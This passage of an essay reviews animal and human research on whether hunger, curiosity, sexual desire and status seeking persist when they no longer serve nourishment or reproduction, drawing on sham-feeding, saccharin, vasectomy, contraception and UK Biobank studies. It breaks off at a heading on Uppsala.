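A resemblance to milk doesn't seem to explain rats' preference for saccharin. Valenstein and Weber note in *Potentiation of Insulin Coma by Saccharin* that rat milk contains 2.8 per cent lactose, a sugar, yet young rats prefer saccharin solution to lactose solution. But they also warn that a substance without calories can still affect the body. In nine tests with 154 rats injected with insulin, more of those drinking saccharin died than of those drinking water. Saccharin may have increased the amount of insulin available, which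 would lower blood sugar. This complicates the experiments but gives Hull little support, since a fall in blood sugar should increase an animal's need for food.

Hull accepted that saccharin was a problem for his theory, and in 1952 he proposed instead that reward came from relief of the sensations that accompany a drive, such as the contractions of an empty stomach. Saccharin solution could then be rewarding because it put something in the stomach. The clay pellets don't rule this out, because they fill the stomach too.

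In a 1952 experiment, Miller and Kessen trained rats in a simple maze, rewarding them with milk to drink, milk pumped straight into the stomach, or salt water pumped in the same way. Both groups that received milk learned, but the rats that drank it learned faster, and the rats that received salt water did worst. Nourishment therefore aided learning even without taste, and taste added to its effect. A full stomach could not explain why pumped milk worked better than pumped salt water.

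Sham feeding removes the bulk of food as well as its nourishment. Gibbs, Maddison and Rolls (1981), in *Satiety Role of the Small Intestine Examined in Sham-Feeding Rhesus Monkeys*, fitted four monkeys with a tube in the stomach and another in the first part of the small intestine. After a night without food, the monkeys could drink a chocolate-flavoured liquid food from a spout for 40 minutes. When both tubes were closed, they took 85 per cent of their meal in the first ten minutes, then groomed themselves, looked around and appeared to fall asleep. When the stomach tube was open, so the food drained out, they began at about the same rate but kept drinking almost to the end, rarely pausing for more than a minute. They did almost nothing else and swallowed 2.9 times as much as usual.

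X-rays of two of the monkeys during ordinary meals showed that food had already travelled well into the small intestine when they stopped eating. Smith and Gibbs tested how much this matters in rats, as they describe in *Gibbs and Smith and CCK Satiation* (2014). Rats that had gone 17 hours without food sham fed for two hours without stopping. When the experimenters infused liquid food into the intestine, the rats stopped and behaved as rats usually do when they have had enough. An injection of CCK, which contains no nourishment, had the same effect. Sham-fed rats thus keep eating when they gain nothing from it, and they stop when they receive the signal that normally accompanies a meal, whether or not they have had one. Similarly, a blowfly may eat until it bursts if an experimenter cuts certain nerves to its abdomen.

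The only result that fits Hull's prediction comes from his own group's 1951 study of sham feeding, which Hageman (1959) summarises in *The Independent Effects of Amount of Reinforcement and Consummatory Behavior*. Sham feeding was a much stronger reward than no feeding but a weaker one than real feeding, and in a single dog the response to it extinguished in eight days. Gibbs and colleagues say that nobody had reproduced this extinction in any species. They cite another dog whose sham feeding stayed far above normal for two years, and they saw no decline in their own monkeys, which they tested often over periods of a year.

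This is strong evidence about what ends a meal but weaker evidence about extinction. In the 1981 experiment, days with the tube open alternated with days when the same chocolate liquid stayed in the stomach, and the monkeys had solid food every afternoon. A follower of Hull could reply that the ordinary meals kept renewing the link between taste and nourishment. The monkeys also had no obvious way to know their food was draining away, so the experiment can't show whether they would have kept eating if they had known. Saccharin is a better test of extinction because it never nourishes, though most rats that drink it also eat ordinary food.

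### What animals learn from missing calories

Animals notice when calories are missing, but one of the first effects is that they eat more. According to *Meal Patterns and Food Choices of Female Rats Fed a Cafeteria-Style Diet*, a rat that sham feeds for the first time drinks about as much as it would in a normal meal, and its intake rises only in later tests. The rat has probably learned how much of a food usually fills it, and stops at about that point until it learns otherwise. Its desire to eat doesn't need to be learned in the same way, and remains after this learned restraint disappears.

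Food without calories is also less attractive than food that nourishes. *Parallels and Overlap*, a review of how signals from the body affect dopamine neurons, which are important for reward, reports that animals like saccharin better than water but much prefer sucrose (table sugar), even when the two sweeteners are equally sweet. They also press a lever more readily for sucrose. Mice that cannot taste sweetness still learn to prefer sucrose, though more slowly, but they do not learn to prefer artificial sweeteners. Sugar therefore has a rewarding effect after the animal swallows it, even if the animal cannot taste sweetness.

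This second reward can also become associated with new flavours. Sclafani (2016), in *Ingestive Classics*, describes a 1968 experiment in which Garvin Holman gave hungry rats a flavoured saccharin drink for five minutes and then infused a nutritious liquid into their stomachs. The rats came to prefer that flavour. Hull's account fits this result well, since the flavour became a secondary reward through its association with food.

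Sweetness itself may get its appeal in the same way. Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food* by separating taste from nutrition. Animals preferred a sweetener and consumed more of it for its taste alone. But without nutrition it was a much weaker reward, and the animals did not work harder for it over time, whereas they did for sucrose.

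This result limits what the saccharin experiments can show, because an animal may still prefer something to water when it will no longer do much to get it. But it doesn't show that sweetness is a secondary reward. Sugar may provide two primary rewards, its taste and its nutrients, while saccharin provides only the taste. An animal would then work less for saccharin even if it still liked the taste.

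Rats that switch from sucrose to saccharin show a similar split. They keep drinking less saccharin than rats that never had sucrose. Their licking pattern, which researchers use to estimate how much an animal likes a taste, also changes after the switch, but it recovers far sooner than the amount they drink.

Even the reward from nutrients depends on a mechanism that can go wrong. *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* describes a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that affect how much dopamine the brain releases after an animal takes in sugar. Mice normally prefer sucrose to the artificial sweetener sucralose, but when the experimenters used light to switch these neurons on while mice drank sucralose, the mice preferred the sucralose. They chose the drink without calories because their brains were responding as if it had them. Mice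 without these neurons had no preference for sucrose over sucralose. The normal preference for sugar therefore doesn't show that mice want nourishment as such and treat sweetness as a means to it.

A liking for sweetness can also harm an animal. In a 1967 study by Valenstein, well-fed rats preferred a weak glucose solution to a saccharin solution, but during 30 days on restricted food they preferred the saccharin, which gave them no energy. Valenstein noted that this does not always happen, but that when it does, the animals may starve unnecessarily. The rats also drank some glucose each day, so calories still sometimes followed a sweet taste, which may have helped keep the saccharin attractive.

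Researchers disagree about the longer-term effects. Swithers and Davidson gave some rats sweet food whose taste predicted calories and others sweet food whose taste did not. The second group ate more and gained weight. Swithers and Davidson argue that when sweetness predicts calories poorly, the body responds less to sweet foods that do contain calories, and that this leads to overeating. But in a later experiment by other researchers, rats learned to prefer flavours that came with nutrients whether or not sweetness had predicted calories in their earlier diet, and the two groups worked about equally hard for sugar.

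### Drugs and beliefs

People provide a further test because, unlike monkeys and rats, they can be told that their next meal will do them no good. If hunger were an instrumental goal, it should weaken when they learn this, just as the commuter lost interest in her train.

Appetite does change when its mechanism changes. Semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and weight loss, imitates GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. In *The effect of semaglutide 2.4 mg once weekly on energy intake*, Friedrichsen and colleagues (2021) gave 72 adults with obesity either the drug or a placebo for 20 weeks, then offered them a lunch at which they could eat as much as they liked. The semaglutide group took in 35 per cent less energy than the placebo group and reported less hunger and fewer cravings.

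Neither group was told which injection it was receiving. Some participants probably guessed from side effects, but the drug gave them no new reason to think that food was useless or that they should not have children. The drug's effects also depend on continued treatment. In an extension of a larger trial, published in 2022, participants regained about two thirds of their lost weight within a year of stopping semaglutide. This would be expected if their appetites had returned, although weight measures appetite only indirectly.

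Surgery gives a similar result, with weaker controls. *Gastric bypass surgery for obesity decreases the reward value* (2012) used a task in which each piece of food took more effort to earn than the last, and recorded when people stopped working for it. After gastric bypass, which makes the stomach smaller and reroutes the gut, the median stopping point for sweets fell by half. It did not fall in a separate group of patients who worked for pieces of vegetable. The patients who lost the most interest in sweets also lost the most weight. Patients knew they had had the operation and had presumably received advice about their diet, so their beliefs could explain some of the change.

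No comparable trial has changed only people's beliefs about what eating is for, but some cases come close. People who receive all their food through a tube know that it nourishes them, but *Negative feedback control of hunger circuits by the taste of food* reports that they need to chew food to quell their hunger fully, even if they never swallow it. Conversely, people choose diet drinks because they have no calories, and still enjoy the sweetness. A dieter may know that her body has enough fat to last for weeks and still be hungry at noon.

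A belief about why hunger evolved doesn't seem to affect appetite, and neither does a decision not to have children. Beliefs about the food itself can, however. Someone who learns that the soup has a fly in it may feel disgusted and stop wanting it.

### Curiosity without a prize

Hull could start from a bodily need when explaining hunger, but curiosity was harder for him to explain because an animal that explores isn't obviously short of anything.

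The clearest early evidence came from a 1950 experiment by Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, with Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer. They gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle that opened when its fastenings were undone in the right order. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) recounts that the monkeys handled the puzzle for many hours and learned to open it without error, although they received no food or water as a reward. The experimenters later added food to the puzzle, which disrupted the monkeys' performance. Harlow and his colleagues concluded that monkeys have a "strong and persistent manipulation drive".

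Robert Butler found that monkeys would also learn a task when the reward was a look into the laboratory or out at a car park. Hull's revised theory explains this no better than his original one, according to the textbook chapter on reinforcement, since it is hard to think of an unpleasant sensation that the sight of a car park would relieve.

A follower of Hull could still say that these monkeys had presumably found food by handling things before, so the pleasure of handling things could be a secondary reward. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne thought this increasingly implausible, partly because exploration appears so early in life. An infant who has had very few chances to find food by exploring can't have learned to explore because it leads to food. Singh and colleagues make the same point about children, who explore very soon after birth.

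The argument depends on how quickly infants learn. Babies also begin to feed soon after birth, and under Hull's equation a few early pairings of looking around with milk would be enough to start a habit. At the learning rate he measured, a single reward gives a habit strength (H) of about 0.07. But a habit that weak would not explain how eagerly infants investigate things that have nothing to do with feeding.

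The extinction test provides a second line of evidence. A secondary reward stops motivating an animal unless the primary reward follows it often enough. According to Singh and colleagues, the opportunity to explore keeps motivating animals without any such renewal, and can even act as a reward for learning something else. They therefore consider the motive built in, like their simulated agent's liking for opening boxes. Persistence alone would not distinguish a built-in drive from a goal that began as a means to something else, but infants also explore, and they don't seem to have had time to learn exploring as a means.

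Interest in any one thing fades once there is nothing left to find out, and in an extinction test this is easy to mistake for extinction. A monkey that has opened the same puzzle hundreds of times may leave it alone, just as a person seldom wants to hear the answer to a riddle twice.

In 1957, Dember, Earl and Paradise put rats in a figure-of-eight runway with horizontal stripes on the walls of one loop and vertical stripes on the other. To a running rat, horizontal stripes look much the same throughout, while vertical stripes make a changing pattern. Rats that at first preferred the simpler loop later spent most of their time in the more complex one, but rats that began with the complex loop rarely switched. To check that the rats didn't just prefer vertical lines, the experimenters then compared horizontal stripes with plain walls, and the rats shifted towards the horizontal stripes. The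 rats' interest had moved to something more complex, whereas extinction would have reduced their interest in both loops.

Some theorists tried to save Hull's theory by adding curiosity, manipulation and activity to his list of primary drives. In a 1959 paper that Barto discusses, the psychologist Robert White objected that this would change the idea of a drive beyond recognition. Hunger arises from a deficit in the body and ends with a meal. Exploration meets no such deficit and tends to die down gradually rather than end with a single act. An exploring animal also seeks out novelty, which should increase its drive to explore, but in Hull's theory only a reduction in drive is rewarding. And if a fall in curiosity is boredom, the theory implies that boredom is the reward for exploring.

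White instead proposed a general motive to deal effectively with the world, active when the body has no urgent needs. This fits play well, but curiosity sometimes competes with urgent needs. Under certain conditions, hungry rats explore an unfamiliar place instead of eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach somewhere new.

People will also risk pain to find something out. Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger at the risk of electric shocks*, showed people videos of magic tricks and asked how curious they were about the solution. They also used trivia questions and, for comparison, pictures of food. Each time, participants were told their chances of winning a gamble, which varied, and could accept or refuse it. If they won, they would get the solution, answer or food, and if they lost, they would get an electric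 shock.

The more curious people were, or the more they wanted the food, the more willing they were to gamble at the risk of pain. In both cases, brain scans showed more activity in the striatum, a region involved in reward, when they accepted a gamble than when they refused one. This suggests that the brain weighs curiosity and hunger against pain in a similar way, but it doesn't show that curiosity is a form of hunger, since the striatum is active in many kinds of decision.

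Knowing how a magician made a coin disappear is of very little use to anyone who isn't a magician, though a participant might enjoy telling a friend. In a simpler experiment, this kind of payoff is less likely to explain people's curiosity. Hsee and Ruan (2016), in *The Pandora Effect*, left people waiting in a room with pens, some of which gave an electric shock when clicked. People who could tell from the labels which pens would shock them clicked about three on average, while those who couldn't tell clicked about five. The second group could learn only which pens were harmless, which had no practical use because they weren't going to need a pen.

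Even so, adults may have acquired a general habit of wanting answers because answers have proved useful to them throughout their lives. Neither experiment can rule this out, because neither ran long enough to show whether the habit would fade. The evidence that curiosity starts out as a primary reward therefore comes mainly from infants and laboratory animals. The two experiments show that adults will give something up for an answer even when they have almost nothing to gain from it.

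## Sexual desire without reproduction

Unlike a sham-fed monkey, a man who has had a vasectomy knows that the biological benefit is gone. He chose the operation so that sex would no longer lead to a child. This makes sexual desire the clearest case of a drive that persists without reproduction. Eating and learning remain useful to people who want no children, but contraception almost completely removes conception from sex, and some methods do so without changing the bodily mechanism of desire.

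People use contraception because they want sex without pregnancy, and many put up with side effects or surgery to avoid conceiving. If people wanted sex only as a means to conception, nobody would buy condoms, because couples who didn't want a child would have no reason to have sex. People would also stop wanting sex once they knew they couldn't conceive.

People can't have learned to want sex from the resulting births either, at least not by the kind of learning Hull described, which needs a prompt reward. They can't feel conception happen, a birth comes about nine months later, and most sex doesn't lead to one.

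Contraception should also make sex less attractive to someone who wants it only to conceive, and more attractive to someone who likes sex but dreads a pregnancy. PsyPost describes a study in which young women had more than three times the odds of having intercourse in weeks when they used hormonal contraception as in weeks when they didn't. They had sex more often as soon as they started, and the increase lasted many months with every method except the injection. Blumenstock suggested to PsyPost that women may find intercourse much more appealing when they control their own fertility. But some women probably started contraception because they had met someone and expected to have sex, so contraception may not have caused the whole increase.

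Easier access to contraception doesn't seem to lead women to seek more partners. When researchers in St Louis gave 9,256 women and girls aged 14 to 45 a free contraceptive method of their choice for a year, they did not become more likely to have several partners, according to HCPLive's *Free Contraception Does Not Increase Number of Sexual Partners*.

### Desire after a vasectomy

A vasectomy cuts or blocks the tubes that carry sperm from the testicles. The testicles still make testosterone, which travels in the blood, so the operation prevents conception without changing the hormones that support desire.

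*Various dimensions of sexual self‐concept in middle‐aged men after vasectomy* (Schmalbrock, Nöckel and colleagues, 2026) used a health survey of Bavarian men aged about 50. Of the 4,388 heterosexual men who gave complete answers, 595 had had a vasectomy, on average eight and a half years earlier. Among other differences, these men were more likely to have a partner, and 90 per cent had children, compared with 73 per cent of the rest.

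To make the groups comparable, the researchers estimated how likely each man was to have had a vasectomy, based on circumstances such as his education, finances, smoking, weight, exercise, how long he had been with his partner and whether he had children. They then paired men who had had the operation with men who hadn't but whose estimated likelihood was about the same, producing two groups of 570.

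| Answer | Vasectomy | No vasectomy |
|---|---|---|
| Had sex with a partner at least a few times a month | 77.9% | 67.5% |
| Had no sex with a partner in the past three months | 5.6% | 11.2% |
| Satisfied or very satisfied with his sex life | 56.3% | 46.8% |
| Considers sex important or very important | 75.1% | 68.6% |
| Would like more sex than he had | 57.0% | 61.1% |

The vasectomy group had sex more often, enjoyed their sex lives more and considered sex more important, but the differences were small. The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. Only one man in the vasectomy group and two in the other group wanted less sex than they had. The questionnaire had no score for desire itself, but another analysis of the same survey found that low libido was no more common after vasectomy.

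Schmalbrock and colleagues warn that vasectomy may not have caused these differences. They surveyed the men only once, so they don't know how the men felt before the operation. Men who choose a vasectomy may already have had more sex and cared more about it, or may have had more stable relationships. The matching accounts for the length of a relationship but not for how happy it was.

Even if selection explains the whole difference, the difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that men want sex in order to have children. If they did, the men who cared most about sex should be the least willing to become sterile. But most of these men already had children, so the survey is better evidence about men who want no more children than about men who never wanted any.

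Studies of the same men before and after the operation avoid part of the selection problem. *A systematic review evaluating the effects of vasectomy* (Helm, Pipinos and colleagues, 2025) includes 20 studies of sexual function and satisfaction. Thirteen of them, with 2,611 men, covered male desire. Ten found no change, three found an improvement and none found a decline. One of the ten used the same Bavarian survey, so the review and the matched comparison are not entirely independent.

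Four studies scored desire before and after vasectomy on a scale with a maximum of ten points. Average desire rose by 0.73 points in one study, 0.5 in another and 0.1 in a third, and did not change in the fourth. Weighted by the number of men in each study, the average rise is about 0.4 points. Helm and colleagues think such improvements are probably too small to matter to patients, and know of no physical mechanism that would produce them. Men may worry less about an unplanned pregnancy, or be glad to stop using another method of contraception.

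Helm and colleagues judged that ten of the 20 studies in the review had a high or unclear risk of bias, and most of the studies did not adjust for other differences between the men. The review also counts results without combining them statistically. *Vasectomy and male sexual dysfunction risk* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) sets out a plan for a combined analysis but contains no results. Still, if desire depended on the possibility of conception, vasectomy should reduce it sharply in nearly every man, and even crude studies would probably detect that.

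### Sterilisation and menopause in women

Tubal ligation blocks the tubes that carry eggs to the womb but leaves the ovaries in place, still producing hormones. If desire depends on the body's mechanism rather than on conception, it should persist after this operation, as it does after vasectomy.

A partner's vasectomy is in one respect an even cleaner test, since it prevents a woman from conceiving with him without changing her body. The review by Helm and colleagues includes three studies of women's desire after a partner's vasectomy. One found an increase, one found no change and one found a decline. The study that found a decline, by Shain and colleagues in 1991, also found that couples had sex less often. If women's desire depended on a chance of conception, all three studies should have found a decline. With so few studies, it is hard to say what else might explain their different results.

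Menopause ends a woman's fertility without any decision on her part. Researchers at the University of East Anglia and two London universities surveyed more than 5,000 British adults in 2022 and found that straight women became less sexually active after 50 (Medical Xpress, 2023). The survey measured activity, so it doesn't show whether desire also declines when it can no longer lead to children. A woman may have less sex because her partner is ill or has died, or because sex has become uncomfortable.

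Menopause ends fertility and also changes the levels of hormones involved in desire, especially oestrogen. Even if researchers had measured a decline in desire itself, they couldn't tell from menopause alone whether the hormonal changes or the loss of fertility caused it. The same survey found that many gay and bisexual men over 70 still had several partners. Sex between men cannot lead to conception at any age, so losing the chance to reproduce can't explain how their sex lives change as they get older.

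### When the mechanism changes

According to Schmalbrock and colleagues, it is a common myth that vasectomy is the same as castration and so causes a loss of libido. Castration removes the source of a man's sperm and most of his testosterone, and it usually reduces desire. The testosterone-suppressing drugs that doctors prescribe for prostate cancer usually reduce it too. Neither a man who has had a vasectomy nor a man who has been castrated can father a child through sex, so infertility can't explain why only the castrated man usually loses desire.

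A man can also lose desire while keeping his chance of having children. If he freezes sperm before hormone treatment, he may still become a father, but the treatment is likely to reduce his desire. Illness and worry probably account for some of the loss in cancer patients. Even so, desire follows hormone levels in both cases, whether or not the man can have children.

*Biological, genetic, neurological and environmental influences on homosexuality*, a review, describes a system for sexual desire that includes the hypothalamus, the brainstem, the spinal cord and several areas of the cortex. Dopamine and serotonin have central roles in it. None of these parts can detect, during sex, whether sperm has reached an egg, so it makes sense that desire persists without reproduction. The hunger of the sham-fed rats similarly depended on signals such as CCK, not on nourishment.

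Unwanted infertility is sometimes accompanied by low sexual desire. *Does Varicocelectomy Improve Gonadal Function in Men with Hypogonadism and Infertility?* reports low desire in 144 of 200 men, and refers to earlier research in which infertility had a negative effect on desire. Low testosterone may explain some of these cases. Infertility could also reduce desire because the couple want a child, and sex now reminds them of their disappointment or has become a task for certain days of the month. A man who has chosen a vasectomy is just as unlikely to conceive a child, but he usually keeps his desire. This suggests that distress about infertility reduces desire, but merely knowing that sex won't lead to a child does not.

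Hormonal contraceptives are a less clean test than sterilisation because they change a woman's hormones. The combined pill prevents ovulation with synthetic hormones and also lowers the testosterone available in her blood. Some women notice less desire on the pill, some notice more, and many notice no difference. A fall in desire may be due to the hormones, and a rise may be due to relief from worry about pregnancy. Condoms, copper coils and sterilisation avoid this problem, but it affects the study that PsyPost describes because the women in it were using hormonal methods.

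### Partners and children before and after the pill

Individuals can still feel sexual desire when conception is impossible. Population data can show whether sexual behaviour still leads to children on average, and in Britain the link between the two seems to have changed in the 1960s.

Siliang Song and Jianzhi Zhang, biologists at the University of Michigan, began by asking why natural selection has not removed gene variants associated with same-sex sexual behaviour. These variants should become rarer if people who engage in that behaviour have fewer children. In 2021 Brendan Zietsch and colleagues reported that heterosexual people who carry the variants have more sexual partners than those who don't. If more partners lead to more children, this could make up for the loss. Song and Zhang suspected that, because of contraception, having more partners no longer led to having more children.

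They tested this in 2023 with data on more than 300,000 people of European ancestry in UK Biobank, a large British database of genetic and health information. The pill became available in Britain to married women in 1961 and to unmarried women in 1967, so they grouped people by the year in which they first had sex. As Medical Xpress' *Contraception, evolution and the genetic maintenance of same-sex sexual behavior* (2023) recounts, they examined two relationships:

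- **Partners and children.** In eight five-year cohorts, they estimated how the number of sexual partners was related to the number of children among people who had had only opposite-sex partners. The relationship was positive before the pill became widely available and negative afterwards.
- **Gene variants and children.** Among people who first had sex between 1950 and 1959, the variants associated with same-sex behaviour went with having more children. From the 1960s they went with having fewer.

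In The Hill's *New study helps explain ‘Darwinian paradox’ of same-sex attraction*, Zhang described the first change more cautiously, as a relationship that disappeared. Either description supports the claim that having more partners stopped predicting more children. Song and Zhang expect the variants to gradually become rarer unless something else maintains them. But a growing share of UK Biobank participants report same-sex behaviour, probably because society has become more open about it. A behaviour can therefore become more common while its reproductive benefit declines, at least for a few generations.

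The number of sexual partners people have had does not measure their desire. A husband may have sex several times a week with the only partner he has ever had, while someone with 20 past partners may have little interest in sex now. The number of partners also depends on opportunity, attractiveness, divorce and age at marriage.

The timing doesn't show that the pill caused the change, because no comparable group of Britons lived through the same years without it. Britain also legalised abortion in 1967, and education, marriage and women's work were changing. People who marry early and stay married are likely to have more children and fewer partners, so a negative relationship between the two doesn't mean that having more partners prevents people from having children.

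UK Biobank is also not representative of the population, as *Epidemic thresholds across sexual behavior groups in the UK Biobank* points out. Its participants were 40 to 69 years old when they joined between 2006 and 2010, and they reported their lifetime number of partners in a questionnaire. The oldest were only about 22 in 1959, so the 1950s group leaves out everyone who first had sex at a later age. That group's members were also in their early twenties or younger when the pill arrived and could use it for most of their reproductive years, so the group is not a true sample of life before the pill.

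Genetic correlations need particularly careful interpretation. In a 2024 follow-up, Song and Zhang reported that variants associated with bisexual behaviour in men were also associated with having more children, but that this relationship disappeared when they adjusted for genetic effects on risk-taking. They concluded that selection for risk-taking maintains the variants. *Confounding fuels misinterpretation in human genetics* repeats the analysis with 18 other measures in place of risk-taking. Sixteen of them, including how often a man had fallen in the past year and how he used his mobile phone, also make the relationship statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the adjustment can't identify risk-taking as the cause. This criticism is of the later paper, but the 2023 paper also uses genetic correlations from UK Biobank, which unmeasured social differences could affect too.

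The timing of first sex and first birth gives simpler evidence that sex and reproduction have become less closely linked. In a 2021 genetic study, Mills, Tropf and colleagues found that the correlation between the two ages among UK Biobank participants was 0.60 for people born before 1941 and 0.31 for those born after 1960. The share of the variation in one age that goes with variation in the other is the square of the correlation, so it fell from 36 per cent to about 10 per cent.

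*The genetics of the timing of sex and reproduction*, a shorter account of the same research, explains that sex used to be more closely tied to marriage, so first sex and first birth tended to come close together. Since then, people have started having sex earlier and having children later. About a third of British teenagers now have sex by 16, while women in many countries have their first child at about 30 on average. If people waited to have sex until they were ready for children, first sex should have become later too.

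The correlation leaves out people who never had children, since they have no age at first birth, so it probably understates how far sex and reproduction have separated. *Life without sex*, a UK Biobank study, includes these people and treats childlessness and never having had sex as different traits. About 1 per cent of its roughly 405,000 participants said they had never had sex, a much smaller share than had no children. But first sex, like the number of partners, is a behaviour, and changing social rules can make it earlier without changing desire.

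### Sex as a bond

Contraception prevents reproduction, but sex can still bring partners closer together. Perhaps desire persists after a vasectomy because it still serves this other function.

Some biologists think sex evolved social functions. In *Prosociality and a Sociosexual Hypothesis for the Evolution of Same-Sex Attraction*, Barron and Hare (2020) propose that same-sex attraction evolved along with other traits that made it easier for people to fit into a group. The Hill mentions a 2023 study of macaques in which males who mounted each other seemed to form stronger relationships. These males supported each other in alliances, and other research has linked this support to greater reproductive success. Barron and Hare's proposal is a hypothesis, and the macaque findings may not apply to humans, but human sexual desire plausibly also evolved partly because of its effects on relationships.

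In an evolutionary explanation, however, a bond matters because of its effects on reproduction. Parents who stay together may raise more surviving children, and a macaque with allies may father more offspring. A closer relationship can't help a couple raise children if they will never have any. It might still increase their inclusive fitness, for example if they help to bring up nieces and nephews, but nobody expects a couple's desire to depend on whether they have nieces or nephews.

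Desire also occurs when there is no bond to strengthen. People masturbate alone, feel attracted to strangers they will never meet, and sometimes want sex with someone they would rather not see again. None of this does much for conception or companionship, and an affair can destroy the relationship a person most depends on. Desire is often strong in such cases, but it should be weak if it tracked the value of a bond.

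The vasectomy studies can't rule out that affection helps sustain desire. Nearly all the Bavarian men who had had the operation also had a partner, so sex could still bring them closeness. Closeness might act as a further reward, much as ordinary meals may have kept the taste of food attractive to the sham-fed monkeys. Someone who has sex only to feel close to a partner is using sex as a means to an end, but the end they have in mind is closeness, not descendants.

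## Status seeking that no longer brings more children

Someone who wants no children may still mind when a colleague gets a better job title, even one that brings no extra pay. Evolutionary researchers explain the desire for status much as they explain hunger and sexual desire, but seeking status can lead people to have fewer children.

In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give someone who seems able to help them reach their goals. Many researchers call this prestige. Dominance, by contrast, is influence gained by frightening or coercing others. Junior surgeons who ask an experienced colleague for advice are giving her prestige, while a boy who hands a bully his lunch money is giving way to dominance. Status also differs from being liked, since people can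 be fond of a friend without looking up to him, and from income, since a rich man's money earns him no deference from equally rich neighbours.

Psychologists disagree about how much dominance contributes to rank among humans. In *Psychological foundations of human status allocation*, Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2020) distinguish theories in which rank depends on competence, on conflict, or on either. Anderson and colleagues leave dominance out of their review and note that few if any scholars think people have a basic need to intimidate others.

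### Is status wanted for itself?

Anderson and colleagues call a motive fundamental if satisfying it affects long-term well-being and health, it drives many kinds of behaviour, it does not derive from another motive, and it appears in people of different cultures, sexes, ages and personalities.

On well-being, they cite studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods in which people with more status were happier, with an average standardised coefficient of 0.45. This could be because happy people win more respect. But when researchers followed business students into their first jobs, the students' happiness rose and fell with their standing. In an experiment, people who imagined an encounter that made them feel high in status also reported greater well-being than people who imagined one that made them feel low in status. That supports a causal effect, though a change in mood during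 an experiment is weak evidence about long-term well-being.

Several kinds of evidence suggest that people care about their status. In a survey of 1,500 office workers, seven out of ten said they would give up a pay rise for a more impressive job title, and filing clerks liked the title "data storage specialist". Across 208 stress experiments, tasks in which other people might judge the participants badly produced more than three times the hormonal response of tasks without that threat. A study of killings in Detroit found that many began with a trivial dispute, such as whose turn it was at a pool table, in which one man felt that another had slighted him.

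Having status also doesn't seem to reduce people's desire for it the way eating reduces hunger. In one experiment, researchers told some participants that they were among the most respected people in their industry. These participants then cared more than the other participants about whether their opponent in a negotiation showed them respect.

The third criterion matters most here, because a motive that doesn't derive from another is close to a final end. Anderson and colleagues test it only against the need to belong. Status still predicts well-being after researchers account for how accepted people feel, and people protect their status in ways that don't make them more popular. For example, they avoid asking for help, even though asking can make others like them more. This is good evidence that people want status as more than a means to acceptance.

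But people could want status as a means to other things. High-status people get attention, influence and better access to scarce resources, and Anderson and colleagues accept that these rewards would probably make people want status even if evolution had nothing to do with it. Respect might then be a secondary reward, which people learn to value for what it brings. The office workers who preferred a title to a pay rise are some evidence against this, though a better title may lead to more money later. Studies of young infants helped to settle the same doubt about curiosity, but the office workers and business students in the status studies have had decades to learn what respect can bring.

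The evidence that people everywhere seek status includes a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, in which feeling respected predicted well-being, but Anderson and colleagues describe the cross-cultural research as scant. In one study of real groups, only 55 per cent of participants wanted to be at or near the top, although further studies suggested that those who chose a lower place did so because they thought the group expected it. The universality criterion doesn't cover whether people want children, so the claim that status seeking persists in those who want none rests mostly on a very common everyday observation.

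### Status and children in small-scale societies

If selection favoured the desire for status, high-status people should have had more children in societies without modern contraception. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) combined 288 results from 46 studies to test this in men. The societies ranged from foragers to farmers with ploughs. The studies measured status by a man's size or strength, hunting skill, wealth or political influence, and reproductive success by, for example, his number of wives, births or surviving children.

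The overall correlation between status and reproductive success was 0.19 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.31). Status accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in reproductive success, although a weak advantage can add up over many generations. Among male nonhuman primates, the effect of rank was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.66 (0.80 on the statistical scale that von Rueden and Jaeggi use). The comparison is rough because the primate studies measured only mating success.

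The source of a man's status made almost no difference. Hunting skill was as good a predictor as wealth or political influence. The relationship was about as strong among foragers as among farmers (0.18 for both). It was somewhat stronger among herders (0.29), but only 15 of the results came from them, and the difference could be due to chance. Marriage customs mattered more. The correlation with surviving children was about 0.30 in societies where men could have several wives and about 0.19 in monogamous ones.

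These results fit an evolved desire for status but can't show that one exists. They cover only men, and von Rueden and Jaeggi say that women may pursue status for different reasons. Most of the measures are traits that tend to bring status rather than status itself. It is also unclear whether status led to more children or the reverse, since a man with several grown sons might gain influence because of them. Finally, the studies didn't measure how much men wanted status.

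### Richer and poorer people in industrial societies

In industrial societies, the relationship between status and number of children differs between men and women. It also depends on how researchers measure status and whether they count people who never had children.

Low-status men are more likely to stay single. Liu and Lummaa (2013) describe this pattern among Swedish men aged 45 to 55 in 2000, and in countries as different as Brazil, South Africa and the United States. According to von Rueden and Jaeggi, richer men in industrial societies have slightly more children than poorer men, largely because poorer men are more likely to have none. A study that included only fathers would therefore miss most of the difference.

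For women, the pattern has changed, at least in Sweden. *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing* (2022) added up the income that Swedes born between 1940 and 1970 received from age 20 to 60. Men with higher disposable incomes had more children in every cohort. Women with higher incomes had fewer children in the early cohorts but more in the later ones. Kolk, the demographer who did the study, says in *Income and fertility* that the common belief that poorer people have more children may be wrong in Sweden.

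The benefits system may explain part of this relationship. Stockholm University's *Swedes with high incomes have more children* (2022) explains that disposable income includes child support and parental insurance, so having children can itself raise it. The relationship for men was weaker when the study used earnings instead of disposable income. But the Institute for Family Studies' *More Babies for the Rich* reports that better-educated Swedes of both sexes are also now more likely to have children than less-educated ones.

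Swedish men with good incomes are still more likely to become fathers than those with poor incomes, so it is too simple to say that status no longer brings children. But parents can also pursue status for their family by having fewer children and spending more on each. Comparing rich and poor people doesn't show whether that eventually leads to more descendants.

### Four generations in Uppsala

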